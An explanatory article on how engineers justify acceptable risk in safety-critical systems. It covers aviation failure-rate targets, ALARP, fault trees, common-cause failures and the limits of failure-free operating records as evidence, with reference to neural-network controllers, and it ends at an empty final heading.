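# Justifying acceptable risk in safety-critical systems: engineered mechanisms, operating records and neural-network controllers

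## Risk targets and the kinds of evidence used to meet them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and railway signalling. Before anyone is exposed to the risk, the builders must satisfy a regulator that dangerous failures will be rare enough. Engineers developed the methods for doing this for machines they had designed part by part and could explain. Designers now propose trained neural networks for some of the same jobs. Nobody can explain such a network the way an engineer can explain a valve or a page of code, so the case for its safety may rely on how well it has performed so far. The strength of that evidence depends on how rare failures must be and on what else the builders know.

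### Risk, faults and failures

Risk combines the severity of a harm with its frequency. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the common formula, severity multiplied by frequency. For a given severity, such as a crash that destroys the aircraft, limiting the risk means limiting how often the event happens, which is why most safety targets are frequencies. The formula is a simplification, since it gives one accident with a hundred deaths the same score as a hundred accidents with one death each. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes risk only as some function of severity and frequency.

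Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is a cause, such as a broken part or a design mistake. It can produce an *error*, which is a wrong value or configuration inside the system. An error can lead to a *failure*, in which the system departs from its required behaviour. Suppose a pressure sensor on an aircraft clogs. The clogged sensor is a fault, and the false altitude in the flight computer's memory is an error. If the autopilot then flies the aircraft towards the ground, the system has failed. A computer that compares three sensors can discard the odd reading before it causes a failure, and engineers call this fault tolerance. Duplication does not protect against a *design fault*, which is present in every copy of a system from the start and shows only when certain inputs occur. Three identical computers running the same faulty program will produce the same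 wrong answer.

The appropriate measure of failure depends on how a system is used. For a system in continuous control, such as an autopilot, the natural measure is the *failure rate*, the expected number of dangerous failures per hour or per mile. An emergency shutdown system in a nuclear plant is needed only when something else goes wrong, so the relevant measure is the *probability of failure per demand*, the chance that it fails when called on. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that choosing the unit takes judgement. Dangerous flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight can be more sensible than a rate per hour.

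Reliability also differs from safety. A train whose brakes lock on whenever a circuit breaks is unreliable but fairly safe, because the failed train stops. A system that is reliable but unsafe is more worrying. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that complex systems often fail when components that each work as specified interact in a way nobody foresaw, sometimes because the specification was wrong. Their examples include the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the aircraft's nose down. ISO 21448, a separate standard for road vehicles, covers a related danger described by the National Academies committee, in which an automated system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities. Any target for a failure rate therefore depends on the required behaviour having been defined correctly.

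### Where 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from

No one can eliminate risk, so someone has to decide what level is *tolerable*, meaning that a regulator or society will accept it given the system's benefits and the cost of reducing the risk. This level varies widely. The Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would. Littlewood and Strigini mention that a moderately dependable surgical robot would often be an improvement, because surgery by humans is already failure-prone. At the other extreme, they cite a processor for urban trains whose probability of failure must be below 10⁻¹² per hour.

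The best-known figure comes from civil aviation, in the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B* (August 2024). The unit of analysis is the "failure condition", which is an effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, such as total loss of pitch control, whatever combination of broken parts or mistakes caused it. Failure conditions with more severe effects must be rarer.

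| Failure condition | Effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less (no calculation required) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

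The figure in the bottom row comes from the requirement that a catastrophic condition be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this requirement into a rate. A modern type makes between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, so the fleet accumulates between 1.5 × 10⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁹ hours. To keep the expected number of events over that exposure near or below one, the rate must be no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

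The target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition came from a rough calculation. In the 1960s, British regulators preparing to certify Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Checking every hazard against one shared total proved impractical, so they assumed, without counting, that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values, reasoning that aircraft built this way have proved acceptably safe in service. The target therefore rests partly on the operating record of a whole design tradition.

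Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for a single failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. Their figure implies roughly 3,300 flying hours per aircraft per year, since 1,000 × 30 × 3,300 is about 10⁸ hours, and 10⁸ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.1. If a design had the full hundred failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic failures over the life of the same fleet would be about ten. This makes the requirement seem less extravagant, and Littlewood and Strigini do not think it unreasonable.

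The FAA treats the 10⁻⁹ figure as a guideline for analysis, not a goal for the accident rate. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not suffice if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The calculation has also excluded software faults. The FAA explained why in *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which the 2024 circular replaced: it is not feasible to assess how many mistakes, or what kinds, remain in a program after development and testing. Littlewood and Strigini object that exempting software is unreasonable when everything else has a numerical requirement, because the difficulty of measuring a risk does not reduce it.

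### As low as reasonably practicable, and a figure for the road

British regulators start with the risk to the individual. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three regions. According to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, HSE had already defined these regions in its 1992 document on the risks from nuclear power stations. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. This region begins at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The bottom region holds risks that people regard as trivial in daily life, and the consultancy Risktec gives its usual threshold as 1 in a million a year. A risk between these two regions is tolerable only if those responsible have made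 it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" goes back to a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. HSE describes the dispute as being over whether it had been reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Under the Court of Appeal's definition, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* reproduces, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may stop only where that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A company that has met the 1 in 10,000 limit must therefore still fit a cheap guard if it would remove more of the risk.

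To compare these limits with the aviation figure, we have to convert them to failures per hour. For someone who lives next to a plant all year (8,760 hours) and would die in any dangerous failure, the public limit corresponds to 10⁻⁴ / 8,760, or about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and the threshold of triviality to about 10⁻¹⁰.

Bloomfield and Rushby work out a target for self-driving cars. American traffic produces a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. A car about ten times safer would cause at most one death per billion miles, or 10⁻⁹ per mile. At an average of 30 miles per hour, this is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which they round up to 10⁻⁷. They doubt that the public would be content with this, and quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought a tenfold improvement was far from good enough. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he thought even 320 due to driverless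 cars would be a disaster. By the same arithmetic, a requirement 100 or 1,000 times stricter than human performance gives 3 × 10⁻⁹ or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, on either side of the aviation number.

Diess's worry has some precedent. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the level that people often regard as trivial. HSE reported that the public was still concerned, particularly about landlords who skipped simple checks.

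The road figure covers the whole car, whereas the aircraft figure of 10⁻⁹ applies to one failure condition among perhaps a hundred, so it is fairer to compare the road figure with the 10⁻⁷ that the Concorde regulators allowed for all systems together. Even that comparison is imperfect, because an aircraft accident tends to kill many more people. But even the least demanding road target, the tenfold improvement, allows only about one death in 33 million hours of driving.

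### Three kinds of evidence

Builders can support a risk figure like this with knowledge of how the system works and fails, evidence about how they developed it, and its operating record.

Engineers traditionally use their knowledge of a system's mechanism to show that it meets a risk target. They list the ways each part can fail, trace the effects upwards, and combine the parts' failure rates into a rate for the whole system, often with a diagram called a fault tree. This works because a mechanical designer understands a part well enough to choose its reliability, within limits, when setting its design and manufacturing parameters. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a software designer cannot do the same because programs fail through design faults, often do things that no earlier system did, and can produce a completely different output after a tiny change in input.

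Evidence about how a system was developed fills part of that gap. Testers can characterise a simple system's behaviour completely, but a complex system has too many states for this, so the FAA accepts *development assurance* instead. This is planned work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C. Following it gives a developer grounds for thinking that few mistakes remain, but does not provide a measured failure rate.

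An *operating record* is the history of a system's use or realistic testing, with the failures seen and the hours, miles or demands in which they could have occurred. It is the most direct evidence of whether a system meets its risk target, but regulators use it sparingly, partly because measuring a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour directly would take something like a billion hours. For a major failure condition, the FAA will usually accept a satisfactory service history of the same or similar equipment, together with a review of the design and installation. The requirements are much stricter for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. Service experience may be sufficient for a very simple and conventional system if the applicant establishes a close similarity in both design and operating conditions. For a complex system, the applicant must rigorously establish similarity in every relevant attribute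 and show that the older design itself complies, which typically requires access to all of its design data.

The FAA was blunter in its 1988 circular about the claim that a particular single failure would not happen. It wrote that service experience without that failure, even if extensive, "can never be enough". The 2024 paragraphs on single failures no longer contain that sentence but still rule out probabilistic methods for making such a judgement.

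Builders bring their evidence together in an *assurance case*, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a hierarchy of claims. The top claim might be that a reactor's shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Narrower claims together justify it, for example that the valves close automatically when power is lost and that the software sends the command whenever the temperature passes its limit. Each of these is supported by still narrower claims or by evidence such as test results, and each step needs a stated reason why the lower claims support the higher one. A critic can then identify which step fails and why, such as tests that never reproduced the conditions of an accident.

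### Neural-network controllers

A *neural-network controller* maps sensor inputs to actions using a neural network trained on data or simulated trials, not rules written by engineers. To keep a car in its lane, for example, engineers designing a conventional controller write a rule for steering back towards the centre in proportion to how far the car has drifted. A neural-network controller might instead work directly from the camera. An image of 200 by 100 pixels in three colours enters as 60,000 numbers. The network multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, repeats this over several layers, and outputs a single number, the steering angle. Engineers choose the layers and supply the training data, which could be recordings of human drivers. An algorithm then adjusts the weights, possibly hundreds of thousands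 of them, until the network's steering is close to the drivers'.

Nobody in this process writes a rule for wet roads or faded paint, and an engineer who inspects the weights will not find one. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers cannot currently understand such components as thoroughly as conventional assurance requires. Others disagree, and argue that careful training, testing and restrictions on the network's behaviour can provide assurance for the network itself. An operating record is easy to obtain, because test cars add to it every day. The question is which of the three kinds of evidence a builder can obtain for a neural-network controller, and whether a good operating record alone can justify relying on the controller where a failure would kill people.

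## How a hardware failure rate is derived from known failure mechanisms

An aircraft manufacturer may claim that total loss of pitch control will occur less than once in a billion flight hours. That rate is far too low to measure, so the manufacturer calculates it. Engineers start with the physical process that breaks a single part, use it to work out the part's failure rate, and combine the rates of many parts according to how the system connects them. They can measure most of the inputs in weeks of testing or a few years of ordinary service.

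### From a crack to a failure rate

Metal fatigue is one failure mechanism that engineers understand. A metal part can break under a load far below its strength if the load repeats often enough. A tiny crack starts at a scratch, a corner or a groove, where stress concentrates. Each loading cycle lengthens the crack slightly, until the remaining metal cannot carry the load and snaps.

The size of the stress cycle drives the process, and its effect can be measured. A machine loads and unloads identical specimens at a chosen stress until they break, and a technician records the number of cycles. Repeating this at several stresses gives a curve of stress against cycles to failure, known as an S–N curve. Over a wide range, many metals follow a power law:

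N = C / Sᵐ

Here N is the number of cycles to failure, S is the size of the stress cycle, and C and m are constants measured for the material and the shape of the part. If m is 5, halving the stress makes the part last 2⁵ = 32 times as long.

Suppose a bracket typically breaks after 100,000 cycles in a test at twice the stress it will meet in flight. Its typical life in flight is then 3.2 million cycles. Brackets of the same design have different lives because their initial flaws differ. Assume that the base-10 logarithm of the life follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. If each flight contains ten stress cycles and the airline replaces every bracket after 32,000 flights, each bracket serves for at most 320,000 cycles, a tenth of the typical life. A bracket would break in service only if the logarithm of its life were at least five standard deviations below the average.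 The probability of this is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The probability of failure per flight averages about 10⁻¹¹ and rises to about 10⁻¹⁰ on the last flight before replacement.

Nobody has observed a rate that low. The estimate depends on extending the bell curve far beyond the data from the few dozen specimens a laboratory might break, and a bracket with a bad forging flaw would not lie on that curve. Designers therefore add a safety margin. Making the bracket's cross-section 20 per cent larger reduces the stress by a sixth and multiplies its life by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Littlewood and Strigini describe such over-engineering as one of the main reasons for trusting a conventional machine before it enters service. If the machine can withstand conditions harsher than any it will meet, it should be very dependable in ordinary ones. This argument holds only if the relevant stress can be identified and the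 response to it is continuous, so that a slightly smaller load never produces a much shorter life.

The bracket test was also an *accelerated test*, since doubling the stress produced in 100,000 cycles the damage that would take 3.2 million in flight. For electronics, testers often use heat. Many of the chemical processes that destroy a chip speed up with temperature according to the Arrhenius equation:

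acceleration = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

T_use and T_test are the temperatures in service and in the test, in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, a measure of how strongly the process responds to heat. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a chip ages about 78 times faster at 125 °C than at 55 °C, so six weeks in an oven at 125 °C are equivalent to nearly nine years of use at 55 °C.

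The conversion is valid only for the process whose activation energy the tester used. A different process with an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts speeds up only about 6.5 times, so the same six weeks represent about nine months. If that process causes chips to fail in service, the test will greatly overstate their life. Too much stress can also introduce a mechanism that never acts in normal use. For example, a bracket pulled hard enough will tear on the first cycle, so the test provides no information about fatigue. An accelerated test can therefore replace years of operation only when the tester knows which mechanism causes the failures and has reason to think that the same one acts at both levels of stress.

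Parts that wear out become more likely to fail with age, so engineers replace them early. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) includes such life limits among the principles of fail-safe design. After the period of early failures from manufacturing defects and before wear-out begins, many electronic parts fail at a roughly constant rate, which engineers estimate by dividing failures by operating hours. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours, a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year with ten copies of the part on board, would have about 30 failures a year, which is plenty of data for the estimate.

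### Listing what can go wrong

To judge danger from part failure rates, an analyst must know what each failure does to the system. *Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) is a bottom-up method for working this out. The analyst takes each part in turn, lists the ways it can fail, and traces the effect of each failure on the surrounding equipment and finally on the aircraft.

Consider a flight-control system with three identical channels, each with its own sensor, power supply and processor. Any one channel can control the elevator, the tail surface that raises or lowers the aircraft's nose. Part of the FMEA for one channel might look like this, with invented rates of a realistic size:

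| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the channel | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position sensor | Signal drops out | Channel detects the loss and shuts down | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Power supply | No output | Channel goes dead | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Processor | Stops running | Timer detects the stop and shuts the channel down | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Connector | Contact opens under vibration | Channel loses its input and shuts down | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

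According to the FAA, an exhaustive part-by-part FMEA is not practical for equipment built from microcircuits. Analysts often list the ways a whole function can fail instead, and compensate with pessimistic assumptions, such as treating every failure of the unit as one that produces the dangerous effect. The FAA also warns that a component FMEA typically covers only the dominant failure modes and can miss others, such as an intermittent short circuit that prevents a monitor from detecting a bad signal.

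An analyst can also list a failure but misjudge its effect. On 4 November 2025 the left engine and its pylon, the structure that attaches the engine to the wing, tore away from a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft during take-off from Louisville. The crash killed three pilots and 12 people on the ground. Investigators found that fatigue cracks covered about 75 per cent of the fracture surface in a bearing component inside the engine mount, according to FlightGlobal's *Boeing flagged MD-11 pylon bearing concerns years before UPS crash*. In 2011 Boeing had told operators about four earlier fractures of this kind on three aircraft, but judged that such a failure would not endanger a flight.

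At hearings in May 2026, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged that they had not realised a failed bearing could cause the lugs that hold the engine to the wing to break (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*). The judgement about the effect of a bearing failure also influenced maintenance. In AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976*, a safety engineer who has worked at Boeing explains that the lugs were classed as secondary structure, which tends to be inspected less often. This account is provisional because the National Transportation Safety Board may not publish its final report until early 2027.

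### Combining the parts in a fault tree

A *fault tree* works in the opposite direction from an FMEA. The analyst starts with the event to be prevented, here the loss of all three channels, and asks what combinations of smaller events would cause it. Logical connections called gates link these events, and most gates are of two kinds.

An *OR gate* applies when any one of several events is enough to cause a failure. A channel fails if its sensor, power supply, processor or connector fails. When the probabilities are small, the analyst can add them. The four rates in the table sum to 10⁻⁴ per hour, so each channel has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour.

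An *AND gate* applies when all the events must happen together. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply. The chance that all three channels fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

This rate is a thousand times lower than the aviation target. An operator would expect to wait 10¹² hours, or more than 100 million years of continuous operation, to observe one such event. Yet the inputs are the rates of failures that a small airline would see every year. With redundancy, engineers can derive a rate too low to measure by multiplying rates they can measure, provided that the multiplication is justified.

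The result also depends on how the channels fail. The figure of 10⁻¹² is for channels that shut themselves down when something breaks. If faulty channels instead send wrong commands, and the system relies on a majority vote to reject them, two faulty channels are enough to defeat the vote. Any of three pairs could fail, so the probability is about 3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which misses the target.

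The calculation assumes that all three channels are working at the start of the hour. But on a ten-hour flight with no repairs, each channel has a 10⁻³ chance of failing, so the chance of losing all three is 10⁻⁹ per flight, or an average of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If one channel can fail without anyone noticing and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, it will be out of action 5 per cent of the time on average. The chance of having no working channel then becomes about 0.05 × 10⁻⁸ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, 500 times the original figure.

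Engineers call such hidden failures *latent*. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that revised the US requirements, the FAA acknowledged that its previous regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now limit that combination specifically. In the FAA's worked example, the probability that the latent failure is present may be no more than 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the remaining failures that could cause the catastrophe may have a combined rate of no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The overall limit of about 10⁻⁹ still applies.

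### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

A fault tree also shows which combinations of failures are sufficient to cause the event at the top. Analysts call such a combination a *minimal cut set* if it includes no unnecessary failures. In the example, each minimal cut set contains the failure of one part from each channel, such as the first channel's sensor, the second's power supply and the third's connector. With four parts per channel, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 minimal cut sets.

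If all three channels move the elevator through the same hydraulic valve, a valve jam is a cut set by itself, and the tree needs an OR gate at the top. If the valve jams once in 10 million hours, the whole system fails at least that often, however reliable the channels are. Aviation rules do not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, so no cut set for a catastrophic failure condition may contain just one failure, even a valve jam calculated to happen only once in 10 billion hours.

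A single valve that really failed at 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would meet the numerical target, but no practical test could confirm that rate. Two parts that each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour also give 10⁻¹⁰ if they are independent, and service data can confirm a rate of 10⁻⁵. If one of them is ten times worse than expected, the combined rate rises only to 10⁻⁹. The single-valve design depends on one estimate, and one overlooked way of jamming could make that estimate wrong by a factor of thousands. The FAA accepts that component data are typically too imprecise for accurate estimates.

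The FAA allows an exception to this rule where any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure would not occur. Much of the airframe falls under separate requirements for strength and fatigue, because parts such as the wings cannot have backups. For most structural parts within systems, however, the FAA does not accept compliance with its fatigue and damage requirements as proof that the parts will never fail, because they could break for other reasons.

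The FAA also treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Having three channels is therefore not enough to satisfy the rule if one shared cause might make all of them fail.

### The common-cause calculation

A *common-cause failure* takes out several redundant parts together for one shared reason, such as a fire that burns through all three cables. The simplest way to include it is with a *beta factor*, written β, which is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause and disable every channel at once. If each channel fails at rate λ, the probability of losing all three in an hour is approximately

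[(1 − β)λ]³ + βλ

With λ = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.01, the first term is still about 10⁻¹², and the second is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. If 1 per cent of failures have a common cause, the system's failure rate is a million times higher than if the channels failed independently, and a thousand times higher than the aviation target. A fourth channel would reduce the first term to about 10⁻¹⁶ but leave the total at 10⁻⁶. To reach 10⁻⁹ with channels of this quality, no more than one failure in 100,000 could have a common cause.

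An operating record cannot practically confirm a β this small. At 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, it takes a billion channel-hours to collect 100,000 channel failures, and the analyst would expect only one of them to be shared. Measuring β directly therefore requires the kind of long operating record that redundancy seemed to make unnecessary.

A shorter record can make components look independent when they are not. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli give an example with three separately written programs, but the arithmetic is the same for hardware. Each program fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, so if they are independent, the voting system should fail at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Suppose that two programs actually fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. In 100 years of testing, about 876,000 hours, the expected number of joint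 failures is less than 0.1. The testers would most likely see none and might conclude that the programs were independent, when the system was several hundred times less reliable than they thought.

Engineers therefore have to use what they know about how parts fail to argue that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli find it reasonable to treat physical failures as independent if the redundant components have separate housings and power supplies, are electrically isolated, and have enough shielding from the environment. Each measure blocks a known way for one event to affect two components. Butler and Finelli do not claim that anyone can prove independence or test for it. Littlewood and Strigini consider the assumption often unreasonable in practice, because components in the same surroundings tend to fail together.

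The FAA divides the search for such routes into three studies:

- **Zonal safety analysis** examines equipment installed close together, for example to see whether a leaking pipe could soak the wiring of two channels.
- **Particular risk analysis** considers outside events such as a burst tyre, a bird strike or lightning, and follows the damage through the aircraft.
- **Common mode analysis** looks for shared mistakes and conditions, such as a manufacturing error that affects every unit or a maintenance error that a mechanic repeats on each channel.

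Analysts can then choose a value of β by judging how well the design separates the channels, and values of a few per cent are common. This judgement is much less precise than a part failure rate, but the system's calculated failure rate depends almost entirely on it. In the example, raising β from 1 to 2 per cent doubles the system's failure rate, as does doubling the failure rate of every channel.

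### A mechanism missing from the model

For a derived failure rate to be believable, engineers need an identifiable stress, a continuous relationship between that stress and the life of the part, and parts with known histories. Experiments and service data can support all three. Where a system is too new for its parts to have known histories, the FAA asks for extra conservatism in the analysis or design. The list of failure modes must also be complete, which no experiment can establish. The National Academies committee writes that safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system and its constraints.

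On 17 January 2008 a Boeing 777 was approaching London Heathrow when the autothrottle commanded more thrust. Both engines began to respond, but at 720 feet the right engine's thrust fell below the commanded level, and the left engine's did the same about seven seconds later, according to the FAA's *Boeing 777-236ER*. Both engines kept running but produced too little thrust, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway. It was damaged beyond economic repair. One passenger was seriously injured, and the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) counted 46 minor injuries among the other passengers and the crew.

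Investigators traced the loss of power to ice. Jet fuel naturally contains a little water, and on a long flight with low fuel flow, ice had built up inside the fuel pipes. It then broke loose and collected on the heat exchanger in each engine, where hot oil warms the incoming fuel, and restricted the flow when the engines needed more. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that the heat exchanger met the certification requirements. Those requirements did not cover this buildup and release of ice because the risk was "unrecognised at that time" (AAIB, *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 1/2010*, 2010).

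The Independent's *Ice 'probable cause' of Heathrow crash-landing* reports that research in the 1950s had identified the problem of ice forming in fuel, but not the possibility that accumulated ice might come loose and restrict the flow. A fault tree based on what engineers knew at the time would have omitted this possibility. More accurate part failure rates would not have helped, since no part had to break.

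The redundancy of having two engines also failed to protect the aircraft. If, for illustration, each engine independently lost thrust once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both losing it in the same hour would be 10⁻¹⁰. But both engines had drawn fuel at similarly low rates in the same cold conditions during the flight, and then both needed more at the same moment. An analyst who did not know that ice could build up and release would have had no reason to treat those shared conditions as a common cause of failure.

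Once investigators knew the mechanism, they could state when it was dangerous. The heat exchanger was susceptible to a high concentration of soft ice when the fuel was colder than −10 °C and flowing faster than at flight idle. Engineers can design and test against conditions stated that precisely. This is an advantage of systems whose workings people can investigate, although in this case investigators identified the conditions after the crash.

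### Why design faults lie outside the calculation

The heat exchanger had a design fault, although it met its specification and nothing in it had worn out. The methods for combining part failure rates do not cover design faults. They cover physical failures, which Butler and Finelli describe as those that occur when hardware wears out, breaks or suffers from environmental effects such as electromagnetic fields.

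Engineers derive a rate for physical failures by testing many copies of a component and measuring how much their lifetimes vary. A design fault shared by all the copies does not produce this variation, because the same conditions trigger it in every copy. If three identical channels share a design fault and receive the same inputs, the beta-factor calculation gives that fault a β of 1, so the second and third channels add no protection against it.

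A fault tree may also contain the same mistake as the system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that analysts often derive the reliability model directly from the design. If the designer left a situation out of the specification, an analyst working from it is likely to leave it out too, and the calculation will give a low failure rate for a system that does the wrong thing.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that building a function in hardware instead of software usually doesn't avoid the problem, because the problem comes from complexity. An engineer can rule out design faults by inspection in a thermostat made from a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. A thermostat with a programmed schedule and remote control is too complex for that, and building the same functions from circuits would leave it about as hard to check. Using circuits does help by discouraging designers from adding functions,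 which keeps the machine simpler.

The rate at which a design fault causes failures depends on how often the conditions that trigger it occur in operation. For the heat exchanger, those conditions were a long, cold flight with low fuel flow, followed by a sudden demand for thrust. The failure rates of pumps, valves and sensors don't measure how often this happens.

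## What a failure-free record proves by itself

The direct way to measure how often design faults cause failures is to run the complete system in realistic conditions and count the failures. An analyst who relies on this count alone treats the system as a *black box*, checking whether its outputs are right and ignoring how it produces them. The calculation is therefore the same for a relay, a program or a neural network.

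A program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time, but nobody knows when such an input will next arrive. Littlewood (2000) concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that software failures need a probabilistic measure too. Butler and Finelli express this as a formula. Suppose a flight-control program reads its sensors ten times a second, and each reading has the same probability p of triggering a failure. The probability of n readings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is almost exactly e^(−λt), where t is the time in hours and λ is the failure rate, here 36,000p per hour.

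### The 3/t bound

Suppose the system has run for t hours without failing. Its failure rate may still be above zero, but a high rate would make such a long clean record unlikely. To find the rate at which the chance of a clean record drops to 5 per cent, we solve

e^(−λt) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln 20 / t ≈ 3/t

A system with a failure rate above 3/t has at least a 95 per cent chance of failing within an operating time t. If a system has run for that long without failing, statisticians call 3/t the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate.

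NASA (2023) gives a general formula for electronic parts. If n parts each run for T hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is −ln(α)/(nT), with α = 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. For 231 parts (three batches of 77) that each run for 1,000 hours without a failure, or 231,000 part-hours in total, the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95 per cent confidence, a system must run for about 3 billion hours without failing. A single copy running continuously would take about 342,000 years to do this, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,300 hours a year, would take about 900 years. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that the whole fleet of a modern airliner type accumulates up to 1.5 billion hours over its service life, which is half the hours required.

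Shorter failure-free records do little to distinguish good systems from bad ones. A system with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 99.9 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failure. A system with a rate of 10⁻⁷, a hundred times worse, still has a 90 per cent chance, so a million failure-free hours provide almost no evidence about which of the two is in use.

The bound also holds only if the test inputs resemble those in later use, someone notices every failure, and the failure rate is constant. If 10,000 copies of a program each run for a week, they accumulate 1.68 million hours, but none will reveal a counter that overflows after 200 days of continuous running. Extra copies also add no evidence if they receive the same inputs.

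### The chance of surviving further use

A confidence limit does not directly give the probability that the system will run for the next year without failing. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, warn against treating a system's failure probability as 1 in 1,000 because a test gave 99 per cent confidence that it was no worse. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, the true figure could be anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and certain failure.

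Littlewood and Strigini therefore prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with the test results. They describe the initial beliefs with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive rates, set by two numbers a and b. Its average is a/b. Roughly, the observer reasons as if they had already watched the system for b hours and seen a failures. Increasing a and b in proportion leaves the average unchanged but makes the belief firmer.

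After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, b becomes b + t₀ and a stays the same. Averaging e^(−λt) over the updated distribution gives the probability that the system survives a further t hours:

P(survive t more hours) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

To represent an observer who knows nothing about the system, Littlewood and Strigini treat every failure rate as equally likely beforehand. This corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula reduces to

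P(survive t more hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some period without failing has an even chance of running for the same period again without failing, so 1,000 failure-free hours give a 50 per cent chance of another 1,000. For a 95 per cent chance of surviving some period, the failure-free test must be 19 times as long as that period. After 1,000 failure-free hours of testing, the chance of running for a further million hours without a failure is 1,000 / 1,001,000, or about 0.1 per cent.

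Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting belief is rather unrealistic. Under it, a rate of one failure a minute is no less plausible than one failure a century. But choosing a different starting belief to represent ignorance does not change the conclusion much. With a = ½ and b = 0, which gives more weight to low rates, the chance of surviving the million hours rises from 0.1 per cent to about 3 per cent. The Bayesian and classical methods also agree closely here. With a = 1 and b = 0, the observer is 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 3/t₀, which is also the classical limit.

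An observer who starts with a stronger belief in the system can reach a much more favourable conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. An observer whose prior belief has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 can conclude this, but already gave the system a 45.8 per cent chance before the test, so the test added only about four percentage points.

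### How long a direct test would take

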